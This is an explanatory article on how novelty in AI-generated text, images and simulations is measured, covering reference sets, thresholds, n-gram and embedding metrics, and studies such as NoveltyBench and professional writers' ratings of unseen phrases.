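# Measuring novelty in generated text, images and simulations

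## What a novelty score consists of and the two errors it can make

A novelty score is a number expressing how much one output differs from a stated set of earlier outputs. Researchers compute such scores for generated stories, research ideas, music, protein structures, crystals and simulated schedules. Some want to know whether a generator merely reproduces its training data. Others want to find the few outputs in a large batch that are worth a person's time. In both cases the score replaces a human judgement that would be slow and expensive to collect, and most problems with novelty scores arise because the score can differ from that judgement.

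### Novelty, diversity, quality and creativity

Novelty compares one output with what came before, while diversity is how much the members of a set differ from each other. *Synthesising Activity Participations and Scheduling with Deep Generative Machine Learning* (2025), a study of models that generate activity schedules, defines diversity as the probability that a schedule is unique within the synthetic sample and novelty as the probability that it does not occur in the real sample.

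Output can be varied or novel without being both. A crystal generator may produce a varied batch in which every structure is a minor variation on something in the training data, and *Continuous SUN (Stable, Unique, and Novel) Metric for Generative Modeling* (2025) gives this as the reason for measuring novelty as well as uniqueness. A language model that produces one unprecedented plot and then retells it a hundred times has novelty without variety. A wide spread of ideas also doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the result inventive. In *How far afield should you go when being creative?*, Rick, Heyman and colleagues used data from 111 people who made mood boards for a children's chair. They turned each idea that a participant encountered into an embedding (a list of numbers produced by a neural network so that similar items lie close together), flattened the embeddings to two dimensions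 and took the area of the smallest convex polygon around them. None of the areas significantly predicted how innovative outside evaluators found the finished boards.

Papers use the word "novelty" for different quantities. *NoveltyBench* (2025), a test for language models, measures how much several answers to one prompt differ from each other and how good they are, so it is mainly a diversity benchmark. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) uses "originality" for difference from the training data and "novelty" for the harmonic mean of originality and quality, so a text with originality 0.9 and quality 0.1 has a novelty of only 0.18. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 82 papers and noted that studies comparing outputs with web text report gains as models grow, while studies comparing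 outputs with one another report declines. Both findings can be right because they concern different quantities.

A high novelty score does not imply high quality. *GENIE* (2026), a novelty metric for stories, had to discard incoherent texts before scoring because a completely incoherent text can look highly novel.

Psychologists who define creativity usually require a creative product to be both new and valuable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though they variously describe value as usefulness, fit or appropriateness. In 2012, Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger called the pairing of novelty with appropriateness the standard definition of creativity. Computational work often multiplies the two. Wang and colleagues define creativity as novelty times quality, so an output that scores zero on either gets zero overall. *Towards Defining, Measuring, and Leveraging Creativity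 in AI Applications* (2026) multiplies newness by value and by a third term, surprise. Whether surprise needs its own term is unsettled. In *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity*, Rossignol, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) argue that a piece can differ greatly from earlier music and still be predictable from bar to bar. But they also cite an experiment in which 43 listeners rated novelty and surprise almost identically, and they have not yet tested their own measures against human judgement.

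Novelty also depends on whom an output is new to. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, calls an idea P-creative (psychologically creative) if it is new to the person who had it, even if others had it before, and H-creative (historically creative) if nobody has had it before. Rossignol and colleagues apply this distinction to music generators. In their account, comparing an output with the model's training set estimates P-creativity, and comparing it with a wider body of music estimates H-creativity. Estimates of H-creativity are always approximate, because no collection holds everything people have made. Wang and colleagues call a comparison with all past human work an imaginary setting, which researchers can only approximate with databases on the scale of the internet or a large library.

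### The four parts of a score

Anyone who builds a novelty score and acts on it must choose a reference set, a representation, a comparison rule and a threshold. Suppose a language model has written a story of a few hundred words in which a lighthouse keeper pulls a bottle out of the sea and recognises her own handwriting on the letter inside. The letter is dated ten years in the future.

The reference set is the collection of outputs the story is compared with. The story is new if the set is the model's last 500 stories and none of them involves a message from the future. It is much less new if the set is the training corpus, which surely contains plenty of time-travel fiction. Some researchers have used answers to the same prompt from other models or from people. *GENIE* leaves the choice to the user; its own test used 3,404 stories by 21 models. Wang and colleagues used the Pile, a large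 public collection of text, because they wanted a broad reference for a general audience. They suggest that the literature of the relevant field might work better in a benchmark for scientists.

The representation is the form in which outputs are compared, and anything it leaves out cannot affect the score. If the lighthouse story is represented as a string of words, it probably shares few long sequences with any earlier text, so a count of unseen sequences (n-gram novelty) would give it a high novelty score. If it is represented as an embedding, it may be close to hundreds of other stories about the sea and solitude. *GENIE* represents a story as a set of answers to questions. One language model writes questions suited to the prompt and assigns each to a feature such as plot, setting or perspective. A model then rates how similar the story's answers are to those found in the reference stories,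 which gives a separate score for each feature. The lighthouse story could score low on setting and high on plot. In *InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that solve technical problems, an agent summarises each solution in a standard form and then scores differences in method, so two programs with different code but the same underlying idea should be rated as similar.

The comparison rule turns many comparisons into one number. A common choice is the distance to the nearest earlier output:

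$$N(x) = \min_{r \in R} d(\phi(x), \phi(r))$$

Here $x$ is the new output, $R$ the reference set, $\phi$ the representation and $d$ a distance measure. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) uses this rule with embeddings as $\phi$, cosine distance (which depends on the angle between two embeddings) as $d$ and the training corpus as $R$. *GENIE* instead averages the dissimilarity over the whole reference population.

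Suppose a new text duplicates one of 1,000 reference stories word for word and lies at a distance of 0.60 from each of the other 999. The minimum distance is zero, but the average is 0.599, so the copy barely affects the average. *Towards Defining, Measuring, and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications* prefers the minimum for a related reason: it always satisfies a condition that the paper sets for every measure of newness, while the average and the median may not. The average is still a sensible measure of how unusual a story is compared with the whole set. The minimum can also give an otherwise unusual story a low score because of one atypically close neighbour. *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (2025) describes a compromise for research ideas, which averages the distances to the five most similar earlier abstracts.

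The threshold determines whether a score counts as novel. *On Generation in Metric Spaces* (2026) counts an object as novel only if its distance from every object seen so far exceeds a set value. It gives the example of protein design, where researchers often accept a generated structure as novel only if its similarity to the closest match in the training data is below a fixed value. Some researchers use the score without a threshold. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity*, for instance, treats novelty as a continuum. A research paper can avoid an arbitrary cut-off this way, but anyone who has to decide which outputs to keep still needs one. A single cut-off also doesn't suit every field. Research abstracts are more alike in some fields than in others, so the same distance can mean a routine paper in one field and an odd one in another. *Enabling AI Scientists to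 Recognize Innovation* warns that the accuracy of a local-distance score drops severely when it is applied to ideas from mixed fields.

### Loose and strict metrics

The simplest rule is exact match, which counts an output as new unless the reference set contains an identical one. An old story with "bottle" changed to "jar" would pass. Exact match is therefore a loose metric, meaning that it classifies many outputs as novel. These include trivial variations, which differ from existing outputs only in ways their audience would not count as new. A trivial variation that passes is a false positive.

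The same looseness occurs in simulated schedules. A comparison to the minute counts leaving for work at 8:01 as a different day from leaving at 8:00. *Synthesising Activity Participations and Scheduling with Deep Generative Machine Learning* used one-minute precision, but some of its models could only produce times in ten-minute steps. This biased those models' scores downwards, as the paper acknowledges, so part of the measured difference in creativity came from rounding.

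A stricter metric classifies a story as novel only if its embedding lies far from that of every earlier story. Word swaps no longer pass, but the lighthouse story may well fail too. The keeper, the sea and the bottled letter are all familiar, and the one fresh idea (whose handwriting it is) might move the embedding only slightly. A strict metric classifies few outputs as novel, so it misses some that are substantively new. These misses are false negatives.

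How strict a novelty score is depends on all four of its parts together. Exact match, for example, is loose only when the representation is detailed. If the representation records only a story's genre and main setting, exact match is very strict, because almost any story will match an earlier one.

Researchers can test for the two errors separately. *GENIE* edited stories one feature at a time, such as the setting, keeping the rest as fixed as possible, and also paraphrased stories without changing their content. A good metric should respond to the edits, which the paper calls sensitivity, and ignore the paraphrases, which it calls robustness. A metric that lacks sensitivity produces false negatives, and one that lacks robustness produces false positives. The paper's metric passed both tests, but language models generated the edits, and people writing new stories might make subtler changes.

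Someone still has to judge whether a change is trivial or fundamental, because, as Boden points out, even a slight change to the rules of a style makes possible something that was impossible before. An error rate for a novelty score always depends on that judgment. If two audiences disagree about the lighthouse story, the same verdict is correct for one and a false negative for the other.

### How the threshold trades one error for the other

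Suppose the audience has decided what counts as new. In an invented example, a generator produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are substantively new and 950 are variants of earlier work. The scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10. The mean score is 0.50 for the new outputs and 0.30 for the variants.

A threshold of 0.40 lies one standard deviation below the mean of the new outputs and one above the mean of the variants. It therefore accepts 84% of the new outputs, about 42, and 16% of the variants, about 151. More than three quarters of the accepted outputs are variants, because there are 19 variants for every new output. Raising the threshold to 0.60 reduces the accepted variants to about 1, but it also reduces the accepted new outputs to about 8 of the 50.

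| Mean score of new outputs | Threshold | New outputs accepted (of 50) | New outputs missed | Variants accepted (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 42 | 8 | 151 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 25 | 25 | 22 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 8 | 42 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 49 | 1 | 22 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 42 | 8 | 1 |

The proportion of new outputs in the example is low but plausible. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), professional writers marked about 7% of expressions in fiction passages as novel.

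As long as the two distributions stay fixed, changing the threshold cannot reduce both errors at once, because any change that accepts more new outputs also accepts more variants. A better representation can reduce both. Suppose a new representation captures plot as well as wording, and the mean score of the new outputs rises to 0.70 while everything else stays the same. A threshold of 0.50 then accepts about 49 new outputs and 22 variants, so it misses fewer new outputs and accepts far fewer variants than the old score did at 0.40.

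The gap between the means grew relative to the spread, from two standard deviations to four. Doubling every score would also widen the gap, but it would double the spread too, and doubling the threshold would then give the same verdicts as before. A larger average difference between new and old outputs is therefore evidence of a better metric only if the overlap also shrinks. The example also assumes that the outputs don't change. A generator rewarded for its score may shift both distributions, and the score may then stop tracking what it was meant to measure (Goodhart's law).

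Which threshold is right depends on what each error costs. Going from 0.60 down to 0.40 with the original score gains about 34 new outputs and admits about 150 more variants, or 4.4 variants for each new output gained. The lower threshold is thus the better of the two if missing a new output costs more than 4.4 times as much as accepting a variant. If the cost ratio is $k$, the best threshold of all is the point at which the expected costs of accepting and rejecting one more output are equal:

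$$t^* = 0.40 + \frac{\ln(19/k)}{20}$$

The 19 is the ratio of variants to new outputs. If the two errors count equally ($k = 1$), the best threshold is about 0.55, and the score still makes about 40 errors, only slightly fewer than the 50 from rejecting everything unread. The best threshold falls to 0.40 with $k = 19$ and to about 0.32 with $k = 100$. A research group that can dismiss a stale idea in a minute, and would hate to lose a good one, should accept a long list of mostly familiar material. A company screening generated images for near-copies of its training data should set the threshold much higher, because one accepted copy may do more harm than many rejected originals.

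## Text: counting word sequences that have not appeared before

The most literal way to measure a text's novelty is to look for word sequences that do not appear in earlier text. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). A text's n-gram novelty is the share of its n-grams that appear nowhere in a reference corpus. The representation is the exact wording and the comparison rule is exact match, so the main remaining choices are the corpus and n.

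### The share of unseen sequences

*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) illustrates the calculation with characters instead of words. The example corpus contains "hello" and "world", and the new text is "lloyd".

| n | n-grams of "lloyd" | Absent from the corpus | n-gram novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l, l, o, y, d | y | 1/5 = 20% |
| 2 | ll, lo, oy, yd | oy, yd | 2/4 = 50% |
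| 3 | llo, loy, oyd | loy, oyd | 2/3 = 67% |
| 4 | lloy, loyd | lloy, loyd | 2/2 = 100% |

The paper's worked example and reported percentages use the share of n-grams that do not occur in the corpus, although one sentence defines the measure as the share that do.

The score can only stay level or rise as n grows, because if a sequence has appeared before, so has every part of it. For small n the score is close to zero, since almost every word and most pairs of words appear somewhere in a large corpus. Merrill and colleagues compared human-written text with their 334-billion-token version of the Pile and found that 5% of two-token sequences and 98% of ten-token sequences were new.

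The rapid rise follows from how quickly the number of possible sequences grows. Suppose that no token is ever more than $q$ likely, given the tokens before it. A writer then produces any particular sequence of $n$ tokens with a probability of at most $q^n$. A corpus of $|C|$ tokens contains at most $|C|$ different sequences of that length, so

$$P(\text{sequence is new}) \ge 1 - |C|\,q^n$$

The corpus has a fixed size, while $q^n$ shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. Merrill and colleagues relax the assumption by allowing one token in ten to be fully predictable, and take $q$ to be about 0.29 for the rest. With the Pile as the corpus, the bound then gives no guarantee below about 24 tokens but ensures more than 99.9% novelty at 30. They concede that the assumption may be strong, but the bound still helped them check their data. A quarter of the documents in the Pile's validation set shared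 a run of 50 tokens with the training text, which is supposed to be separate. Chance could not produce that many matches, so the validation set must contain duplicates of training text. They therefore took their main human baseline from Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was compiled.

The choice of n determines how strict the metric is. Almost no two-token sequences count as novel, while nearly all thirty-token sequences do unless they come from copied passages. Only lengths in between distinguish one ordinary text from another.

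The 2024 results on generated text are now mainly of historical interest. Merrill and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of small open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Compared with human text, the largest model's text had a slightly higher share of sequences that were not in the training data at lengths up to four tokens, and a lower share at longer lengths. At ten tokens, 93% of its sequences were new. Larger models copied more than smaller ones, as did models restricted to the most likely tokens. Many of the repeated sequences were software licences and boilerplate code. An earlier study by McCoy and colleagues, with smaller models and far less training text, had found the opposite, with less novelty than human text in short sequences and more in long ones. If the pattern reversed once with scale, there is little reason to assume that it holds for models many times larger than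 Pythia.

Incoherent text can also score as novel by this measure. Merrill and colleagues note that "n-gram n-gram n-gram n-gram" does not appear in Dolma, a corpus of about three trillion tokens, so it counts as a novel 4-gram. This is one reason some researchers combine n-gram novelty with a quality rating.

### Searching trillions of tokens

A simple way to look up n-grams is to store a table of every n-gram in the corpus and its count. The table grows almost exponentially with n. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a table of 5-grams alone would take up 28 terabytes, according to *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024). The paper's search engine, also called infini-gram, instead uses a suffix array, which handles sequences of any length.

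A suffix array lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the toy corpus "aabaca", the list has the four positions that start with "a", then the one that starts with "b", then the one that starts with "c". All occurrences of a search string are therefore next to each other in the list. The program finds the first and last occurrences by repeatedly halving the search range, and their positions in the list give the count. The index needs seven bytes per token. Counting an n-gram in 1.4 trillion tokens took less than 20 milliseconds on average, regardless of the n-gram's length.

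Merrill and colleagues built an index whose query time doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, but it needs 29 bytes per token. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) compresses its index, which saves space but makes queries slower. It works on raw bytes, so the text doesn't have to be split into tokens first.

Fast counting also makes a graded score possible. Instead of asking whether a sequence has occurred, infini-gram can estimate how predictable each word is from the corpus. It takes the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the corpus at all, and checks how often the word in question came next:

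$$P_\infty(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1}) = \frac{\text{count}(w_{i-n+1} \dots w_i)}{\text{count}(w_{i-n+1} \dots w_{i-1})}$$

Here $n-1$ is the length of that longest run. Shortening the context until it matches something is called back-off. Suppose the lighthouse story contains the words "the keeper recognised her own handwriting". If "keeper recognised her own" never occurs in the corpus, the program drops "keeper" and looks up "recognised her own". If that occurs 400 times and "handwriting" follows it 30 times, the probability of "handwriting" is 0.075.

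A phrase's perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of its words' probabilities. A three-word phrase with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 has a perplexity of 10. High perplexity means the wording is hard to predict from the corpus, even if every short sequence in it has occurred before.

Back-off stops as soon as the context matches, so the next word may never have followed that context in the corpus. If it hasn't, its probability is zero and the perplexity of the phrase is infinite. For this reason, Liu and colleagues avoid calculating the perplexity of their model on its own. For more than half of the tokens in their human-written sample, the longest matching context had only one continuation in the corpus, and in about a quarter of those cases the writer used a different one. At least one token in eight therefore had a probability of zero. A novelty score based on perplexity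 needs an extra rule for these cases, and the rule will affect many phrases.

### The Creativity Index

In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) asked how much of a text someone could piece together from snippets already on the web. L-uniqueness is the share of a text's words that are not part of any sequence of L or more words matching text on the web. The Creativity Index sums L-uniqueness over a range of L, normally from 5 to 12. They chose this range because L-uniqueness was close to zero for most texts at L = 5 and close to one at L = 12.

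The twelve-word sentence "She pulled the bottle out of the sea and knew the writing" might have only one match of five or more words, "the bottle out of the sea". At L = 5 and L = 6, the match covers six words and leaves six, so L-uniqueness is 0.5. From L = 7 to L = 12, the match is too short to count, so L-uniqueness is 1. The index is the sum of these eight values, 0.5 + 0.5 + 6 = 7, out of a maximum of 8.

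Lu and colleagues wrote an algorithm called DJ Search to find the matches. It starts with the first L words and uses infini-gram to check whether the corpus contains them. If so, it adds the next word and checks again. If not, it drops the first word and continues, because any longer sequence from that starting point would also fail to match. This takes at most two queries per word, so a 256-word text needs no more than 512, while checking every possible sequence would take about 32,000.

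DJ Search can also look for near-verbatim matches. To compare two phrases, it pairs each content word in one with the closest word in the other, judged by embedding similarity, and averages the distances. It does this in both directions and keeps the larger average, so a phrase that merely contains the other's words doesn't automatically match. Because this takes a lot of computation, the program compares phrases only in the documents that a keyword search ranks as most similar to the whole text. It can therefore miss a paraphrase in a document about something else.

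With exact matching, professional writers and historical figures scored on average 66.2% higher than models of the time, such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat. Training on human preferences lowered the models' scores by 30.1% with exact matching, but by 8.9% when near-verbatim matches also counted. The larger drop may therefore reflect a narrower range of stock phrasing more than a loss of content. However, *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) cites a later study with a similar n-gram metric in which this training increased novelty.

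The choice of reference corpus can also bias the comparison with human writers in two ways. Companies train some models on private text, and output copied from that text looks original when the corpus contains only the public web, which inflates the models' scores. A famous speech would score zero if the corpus contained it, so Lu and colleagues removed documents that copy or quote the human text or mention its author or title, which can only raise the human text's score. The novels in their main comparison postdated the corpus and didn't need this filtering, but the poems and speeches did.

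The index is still in use, for example as one of five automatic metrics in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), but papers calculate it differently. *CreativityPrism* (2025) divides the sum by 8 and leaves out near-verbatim matching, partly because the result depends heavily on the similarity threshold. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) sums only over n-gram lengths 5 to 7. *ParaPO* (2025) averages the share of unseen n-grams over lengths 5 to 11, which is the same as ordinary n-gram novelty. With the same corpus, the sentence about the bottle would score 7 by the original method and 0.875, 2 and 0.94 by the other three.

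Percentage differences also depend on the range of lengths. If a human text scores 3 and a generated one scores 2, the human score is 50% higher. Adding two longer lengths at which both texts are fully unique raises the scores to 5 and 4, so the human score is only 25% higher. A statement that human writing is 66% more creative by this index therefore means little unless the range of lengths is also given.

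It is also unclear how well the index identifies creative writing. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, the scores of creative and uncreative texts overlapped substantially, even when the researchers compared embeddings instead of exact matches. The exact-match version also counts paraphrases of existing text as novel.

### Professional writers judge unseen phrases

Saakyan and colleagues (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) ran the most direct test of n-gram novelty against human judgement. They asked 26 professional writers to read passages closely and rate individual expressions, typically a clause or a phrase between punctuation marks.

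The main study used 50 human-written passages of about 400 words from fiction in the *New Yorker*. Two open models, OLMo (7 billion parameters) and OLMo-2 (32 billion), each wrote 25 passages from one-sentence summaries of these. The researchers chose these models because their training data is public and could be searched for exact matches. A small follow-up added five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, both frontier models in 2025. Three writers rated each passage in the main study and four rated each in the follow-up, producing 8,618 annotations in total.

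The writers judged whether each highlighted expression was sensical (made sense on its own), pragmatic (made sense in context and flowed naturally) and novel (unusual, surprising or original in the context of the passage). An expression counted as creative only if the same writer said yes to all three. The study measured n-gram novelty as the logarithm of infini-gram perplexity, not as the share of unseen n-grams.

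Each increase of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty multiplied the odds of a creative verdict by 1.96. Yet for expressions in the top quarter of n-gram novelty, about 91% of the verdicts were "not creative". Creative verdicts were so rare that even nearly doubling their odds left them a small minority. Based on the paper's coefficients, a typical writer had about a 3.6% chance of calling a human-written expression of average novelty creative, rising to 6.8% at one standard deviation above the average and 12.5% at two.

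One false positive came from GPT-5, which described someone saying the morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The phrase scored very high on n-gram novelty but was not pragmatic, meaning that it didn't make sense in context. Most of the false positives did make sense but didn't strike the writers as new. Writers marked expressions as not pragmatic in about 8% of the annotations, or roughly 690 times, while the top quarter by n-gram novelty contained about 3,570 verdicts of "not creative". Even if all 690 fell in that quarter, they would account for less than a fifth of those verdicts.

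Conversely, the study found that about 25% of the expressions that at least one writer considered creative had below-average n-gram novelty, and 8% were in the lowest quarter. One was "you're the ugliest woman I've ever seen". Each word follows predictably from the last, but the line interrupts an otherwise innocuous description of a date, and the writer who picked it out valued the sudden turn. Searching a corpus for the phrase could not detect that turn. A filter that kept only expressions with above-average novelty would lose about a quarter of the creative ones, and most of the phrases it kept would still be unremarkable.

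Both figures for missed expressions are probably too low. The software highlighted only about half of the expressions in each passage, choosing those with a larger share of unseen n-grams. Writers could pick out others they found creative, and the analysis treated the rest as not novel. Creative phrases made of familiar sequences were therefore more likely to be counted as uncreative. This may also have made the relationship between n-gram novelty and creativity look stronger than it is.

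An increase of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty lowered the odds that an expression made sense in context by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for OLMo-2. Human-written text showed no such effect. The difference from human writing is clear only for OLMo-2, and it is small in absolute terms. As judged by a typical writer, the share of OLMo-2's expressions that don't make sense in context rises from about 1.3% at average novelty to 3.2% at two standard deviations above it. GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 showed a similar tendency, but it was not statistically significant with ten passages. The odds that a writer found an expression creative were about half as high for these two models as for the *New Yorker* authors.

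Saakyan and colleagues then tested whether language models could do the writers' job. They gave models the same instructions and scored their picks with F1, which combines the share of picks that are right with the share of right answers found, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 with a few examples scored 41.3 at finding novel expressions, against 9.6 for random picks. It scored only 13.5 at finding expressions that didn't fit their context, against 2.3 for random picks. A model used this way is therefore somewhat useful for detecting novelty, but would miss much of the awkward writing that n-gram novelty also fails to filter out.

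In a separate set of 450 comparisons, experts chose between trained writers' and language models' imitations of famous authors. The number of novel expressions GPT-5 found per word predicted the experts' choices slightly better than the Creativity Index did. A difference of one standard deviation in GPT-5's score multiplied the odds of preference by 1.88, compared with 1.66 for the index. The paper presents this as evidence that GPT-5's judgments are closer to expert taste, but the two statistical models fit the data almost equally well, and adding GPT-5's score to the index improved the fit only marginally (p = 0.096).

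### What ratings of single expressions can show

The 91% figure counts against n-gram novelty as a measure of creativity, but has little bearing on its original use as a test for copying. If a dull sentence appears nowhere in the training data, that is still evidence that the model didn't copy it. The writers judged whether a phrase was surprising in context and weren't asked to recall earlier uses of it, so they could correctly call a phrase novel even if thousands of people had written it.

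The ratings also depend a lot on personal taste. The paper reports an average agreement on novelty of 0.78, using a version of kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) that assumes raters who guess would say yes half the time. But the writers said yes only about 7% of the time. Raters who each marked a random 7% of expressions would score about 0.74 on the same measure, mostly because they would nearly always say no. The writers therefore agreed that most expressions were not novel, but agreed much less about which ones were. When the paper counts an expression as creative if any one writer found it so, the failure rate in the top quarter drops from 91% to 79%. The lower figure is relevant if a phrase has to impress only one reader rather than most.

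The human passages came from one of the most selective fiction markets in English, so the gap between people and models would probably be smaller with average writers. The results also may not apply to research abstracts or technical writing, where unusual phrases are more often mistakes than good writing.

Ratings of single expressions also miss originality that takes more than a phrase to establish. The most original thing in the lighthouse story emerges only when the reader connects the handwriting on the letter with a date ten years in the future. The sentences that supply those facts could each be plain and familiar, so a writer marking expressions might pass over all of them, and a search of the corpus might not flag them either.

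## Text: comparing meanings instead of wording

Counting unseen word sequences gives a paraphrase of an old story a high novelty score. Comparing embeddings should avoid this, because sentences with similar meanings should have similar embeddings even if they share few words. Researchers have tested how far embedding-based scores depend on content rather than wording, with mixed results.

### Nearest neighbour, average and centroid

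The usual way to compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is cosine distance:

$$d(u, v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. The distance is 0 if they point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

There are several ways to turn a new text's distances from the reference texts into one score. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), a study of AI agents that work on machine-learning problems, calculates three scores for each attempt: the distance to the most similar earlier attempt, the average distance to all earlier attempts, and the distance to their centroid (the average of their embeddings).

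These measures can disagree. Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, so that a single angle describes each one. The reference set has ten sea stories, all at 0°, and ten space-travel stories, all at 90°. A new story that lightly reworks a sea story lies at 10°. Another new story, which combines the two subjects as none of the twenty does, lies at 45°.

| New story | Distance to nearest neighbour | Average distance | Distance to centroid |
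|---|---|---|---|
| Reworked sea story (10°) | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Combination of sea and space (45°) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

The combination is far more novel than the reworking under the nearest-neighbour rule, but less novel under the other two. It lies exactly in the middle of the reference set, so its distance to the centroid is zero, even though no earlier story is close to it. A score based on averages can therefore penalise writers for combining familiar things in a new way.

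For a fixed reference set, the average distance and the distance to the centroid rank texts in the same order. If every embedding has length 1, the average distance is $1 - \|c\|\cos\theta$ and the distance to the centroid is $1 - \cos\theta$, where $c$ is the centroid and $\theta$ is the angle between $c$ and the new text's embedding. Both rise with $\theta$, so reporting both adds little.

A text's nearest-neighbour distance can only fall or stay the same as the reference set grows, because an added text becomes the nearest neighbour only if it is closer than the current one. Scores measured against reference sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

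*One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) measures a response's novelty by its distance from its nearest neighbour among several responses by the unmodified model, and a model's diversity by the average distance between two of its responses to the same prompt. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also measures both, using lists of solutions to design problems from five language models. Its reference set for novelty is the ideas that models produce in response to two plain control prompts. Qwen3's lists were the least diverse of the five (0.403), but its ideas were the second most novel (0.509).

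However, the paper describes diversity in two ways. The main text describes it as the average distance between all pairs of ideas in a list, while the formula in the appendix averages each idea's distance to its nearest neighbour. For a list of ten ideas made up of five pairs of duplicates, with a distance of 0.60 between ideas from different pairs, the first calculation gives 0.53 and the second gives 0. (Determinant-based scores, which some training methods use as a reward, would also give 0.) The appendix formula also favours short lists, because an idea in a long list is more likely to have a close neighbour. Llama 3.1 had the highest diversity (0.485), just ahead of Grok 4.1 (0.482), but it wrote about 9 ideas per list, while Grok wrote about 20.

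*Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* compares an idea with its neighbours to correct for differences between research fields. The algorithm calculates the idea's average distance to the 50 nearest abstracts, then does the same for each of the idea's 100 nearest neighbours. The score is the percentage of those neighbours whose average is no larger than the idea's. An average distance of 0.30 scores 90 in a crowded field, where 90 of the 100 neighbours have averages of 0.30 or less, but 20 in a sparse field, where only 20 do.

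No comparison rule can make up for embeddings that put the wrong texts close together. *StructSim* (2026), a study of ways to compare ideas, asked people which of two ideas was more similar to a third. Embeddings of the whole text agreed with the majority in 51% to 52% of 233 cases, no better than chance. Embeddings of extracted key phrases reached 56% at best, which could still be luck with so few cases. The two embedding models tested were small, so larger ones may do better. In another experiment, experts rated ideas that different methods had selected to extend an existing set. On a five-point scale for novelty, ideas selected with embeddings averaged 2.12, and ideas selected with the paper's own method, which represents ideas as graphs, averaged 3.37.

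### NoveltyBench: counting different answers

*NoveltyBench* replaces the distance with a yes-or-no judgment of whether a user who has seen one answer would benefit from seeing the other. If not, the two answers are functionally equivalent. Two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent by this definition.

The researchers judged 1,100 pairs of model answers in this way and used 1,000 of them to fine-tune DeBERTa, a small language model, as a classifier. To score a model on a prompt, they sample k answers, normally ten, and go through them in order. The classifier compares each answer with a random member of every class found so far. The answer joins the first class it matches, or starts a new class if it matches none. The score, called distinct-k, is the number of classes at the end.

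The benchmark has 1,100 prompts that people would answer in many different ways. The researchers wrote 100 of them, such as "Tell me a riddle" and "List a capital city in Africa", and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT.

A second score, utility, also takes quality into account. It assumes that after each answer the user asks for another with probability 0.8, so each answer counts for 0.8 times as much as the one before it. The score is the weighted average quality of the answers, with repeats counted as zero:

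$$U = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} 0.8^{\,i-1}\, n_i\, u_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} 0.8^{\,i-1}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the quality of the $i$-th answer, which a reward model rates from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer starts a new class and 0 if it doesn't. A model that gives ten different answers of quality 8 has a utility of 8, while one that gives the same answer of quality 8 ten times has a utility of 1.8, because only the first counts.

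The paper tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. These are some of the results for ten answers per prompt:

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

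Sixteen of the 20 models gave fewer than four different answers on average. When asked five times for the best car to buy in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid every time. Smaller models often gave more varied answers than larger ones from the same family, but GPT-4o was more varied than GPT-4o mini, and the largest Llama was more varied than the 70B version. The 1B Llama gave the largest number of different answers, but many were poor, so its utility score was among the lower ones.

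Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 curated prompts themselves. As a group, they gave more varied answers than most of the models, and they named eight different cars in response to the car question. This compares eight people with one model, and the researchers concede that any one person would probably give the same answer each time. When they kept a model's earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro roughly matched the group's diversity. These models could evidently produce varied answers but didn't when sampled independently.

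All of these counts depend on the classifier, which makes many mistakes. Its reported accuracy on 100 held-out pairs is 79% in the main text and 71% in the appendix. A 20% error rate, independent across comparisons and the same for equivalent and different answers, would split ten equivalent answers into about 2.0 classes on average and ten entirely different answers into about 5.5. The measured averages run from 1.76 to 6.74, so the real errors can't be spread so evenly. The classifier is probably more accurate on near-identical answers and on very different ones than on the cases in between. Classifier error is unlikely to explain large gaps, such as the one between Gemma 2 2B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it could explain a gap of a few tenths.

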